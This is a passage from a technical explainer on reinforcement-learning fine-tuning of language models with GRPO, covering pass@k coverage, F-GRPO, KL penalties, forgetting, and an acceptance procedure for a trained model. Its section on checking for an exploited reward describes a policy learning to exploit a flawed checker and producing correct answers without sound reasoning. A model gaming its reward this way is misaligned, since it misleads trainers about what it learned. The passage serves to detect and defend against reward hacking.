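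|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 71% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 66% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 44% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 19% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

The worst group size depends on the success rates, so the two patterns need not match exactly. Groups of two are also not a remedy without drawbacks, since part of their advantage may be that the policy changed less.

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − k/G)^γ, where k is the number of successes, G is the group size and γ is usually 0.5. In a group of 16, the advantages keep 97% of their weight if there is one success and 25% if there are 15. With groups of eight, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and its pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. Just lowering the learning rate to match the average size of the updates gave 69.2% and 37.8%, so most of the gain in pass@256 on these tests came from smaller steps.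 F-GRPO had a clearer advantage on other kinds of task, with a pass@256 of 63.3% against 57.9%.

A tuned KL penalty did better still on mathematics coverage, at 72.0%, with pass@1 at 37.2%. This contradicts Yue and colleagues, who found a penalty harmful but tried only one coefficient. It is therefore still unclear how the penalty affects coverage, and a trainer who cares about coverage has to measure it.

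### Forgetting and distance from the start

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. GRPO used a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared models that did equally well on the new task.

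As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly constant with GRPO but fell with supervised training, most sharply for mathematics. Forgetting correlated with the forward KL divergence, measured on the new task's prompts and averaged over the starting model's responses. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language models.

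A small image-recognition experiment gave a clearer result. The team trained a network on digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far its weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. The network forgot even less after supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence than after reinforcement learning.

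The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights outputs the model already produces, so when many policies would succeed, it tends to end at one near the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions, that policy gradient methods reach the closest fully successful policy, which in the ideal case is the filtered model. GRPO may not reach that policy in practice, since the single update above raised the ratio of common to rare successes from 9:1 to about 15:1.

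Other evidence weakens the link. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that GRPO causes less forgetting than supervised training, but it reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. Piskorz and colleagues distilled small models, varying the source of the training text and the learning rate separately. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the text, scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher. That experiment did not involve reinforcement learning, but it suggests that small updates may explain some of the reduction in forgetting that *RL's Razor* attributes to sampling from the model itself.

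These results suggest that a model trained without an anchor does not necessarily move far from its starting point. Removing the KL penalty allows drift but doesn't determine how much occurs. The rarity of the target behaviour doesn't determine it either, since the minimum forward KL divergence for 90% success stays at about 2.3 nats however rare the behaviour was. In principle, a model could therefore learn a very rare behaviour with little forgetting.

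Nobody has yet tested this with a cold start, and the usual remedy for a cold start, supervised training on demonstrations, is the kind of training that caused more forgetting. Tests for forgetting should therefore compare the final model with the model before it was trained on demonstrations.

### Checking for an exploited reward

A high success rate means little if the checker is wrong, and this problem is especially serious when the desired behaviour is rare. If the checker in the running example wrongly accepts one failure in a thousand, the starting model produces as many false successes as real ones. GRPO reinforces both equally, so half of the first learning signal is false even though the checker is 99.9% accurate on failures.

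The most direct protection is a second checker not used in training, such as hidden unit tests or a different answer parser. Trainers can use both checkers to score the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint. If the training score keeps rising while the second score levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the first checker. With a learned reward model, the second score should come from people, since another reward model may share its errors.

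Someone also has to read the responses, including the rewarded ones. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is sound, or that the model's written reasoning led to the answer. If the model is meant to learn a method and not just produce correct answers, the reader should check the method.

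### An acceptance procedure

The procedure below applies these checks to the running example, with a target success rate of 90%. It assumes 200 held-out prompts, each with a starting success rate of 0.1%.

1. **Record the starting point.** Save the model from before any demonstrations and set the pass marks before training. Make 256 attempts at each prompt. The 51,200 attempts should produce about 51 successes, spread over roughly 45 prompts. Check all of them by hand, since false successes matter most here.

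2. **Measure the new success rate.** Make one attempt per prompt with the trained model. If 180 succeed, the rate is 90%, give or take about four percentage points.

3. **Verify the successes.** Run the second checker on all 180 and read 100 of them. If none of the 100 is wrong, the share of false successes is probably below 3%.

4. **Look for lost solutions.** Repeat the 256 attempts and list the prompts gained and lost, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends. Most of the original 45 prompts will have had only one success, which is too few to establish a loss. Include related tasks that the starting model solved more often, and treat a loss as firm only where it had at least five successes.

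5. **Test unrelated abilities.** Run the same general benchmarks on both models, and measure the KL divergence on the target prompts. The policy's divergence from the starting model must be at least 5.9 nats. If it is 60, most of the change has nothing to do with the success rate, and comparing token probabilities will show where it lies.

6. **Choose the checkpoint and describe it accurately.** If the last checkpoint fails step 4 or 5, try an earlier one with nearly the same pass@1. If one passes every step, the trainer can say that a rare behaviour has become reliable. Calling it new would be wrong, because the starting model could match it with about 2,300 attempts per prompt.
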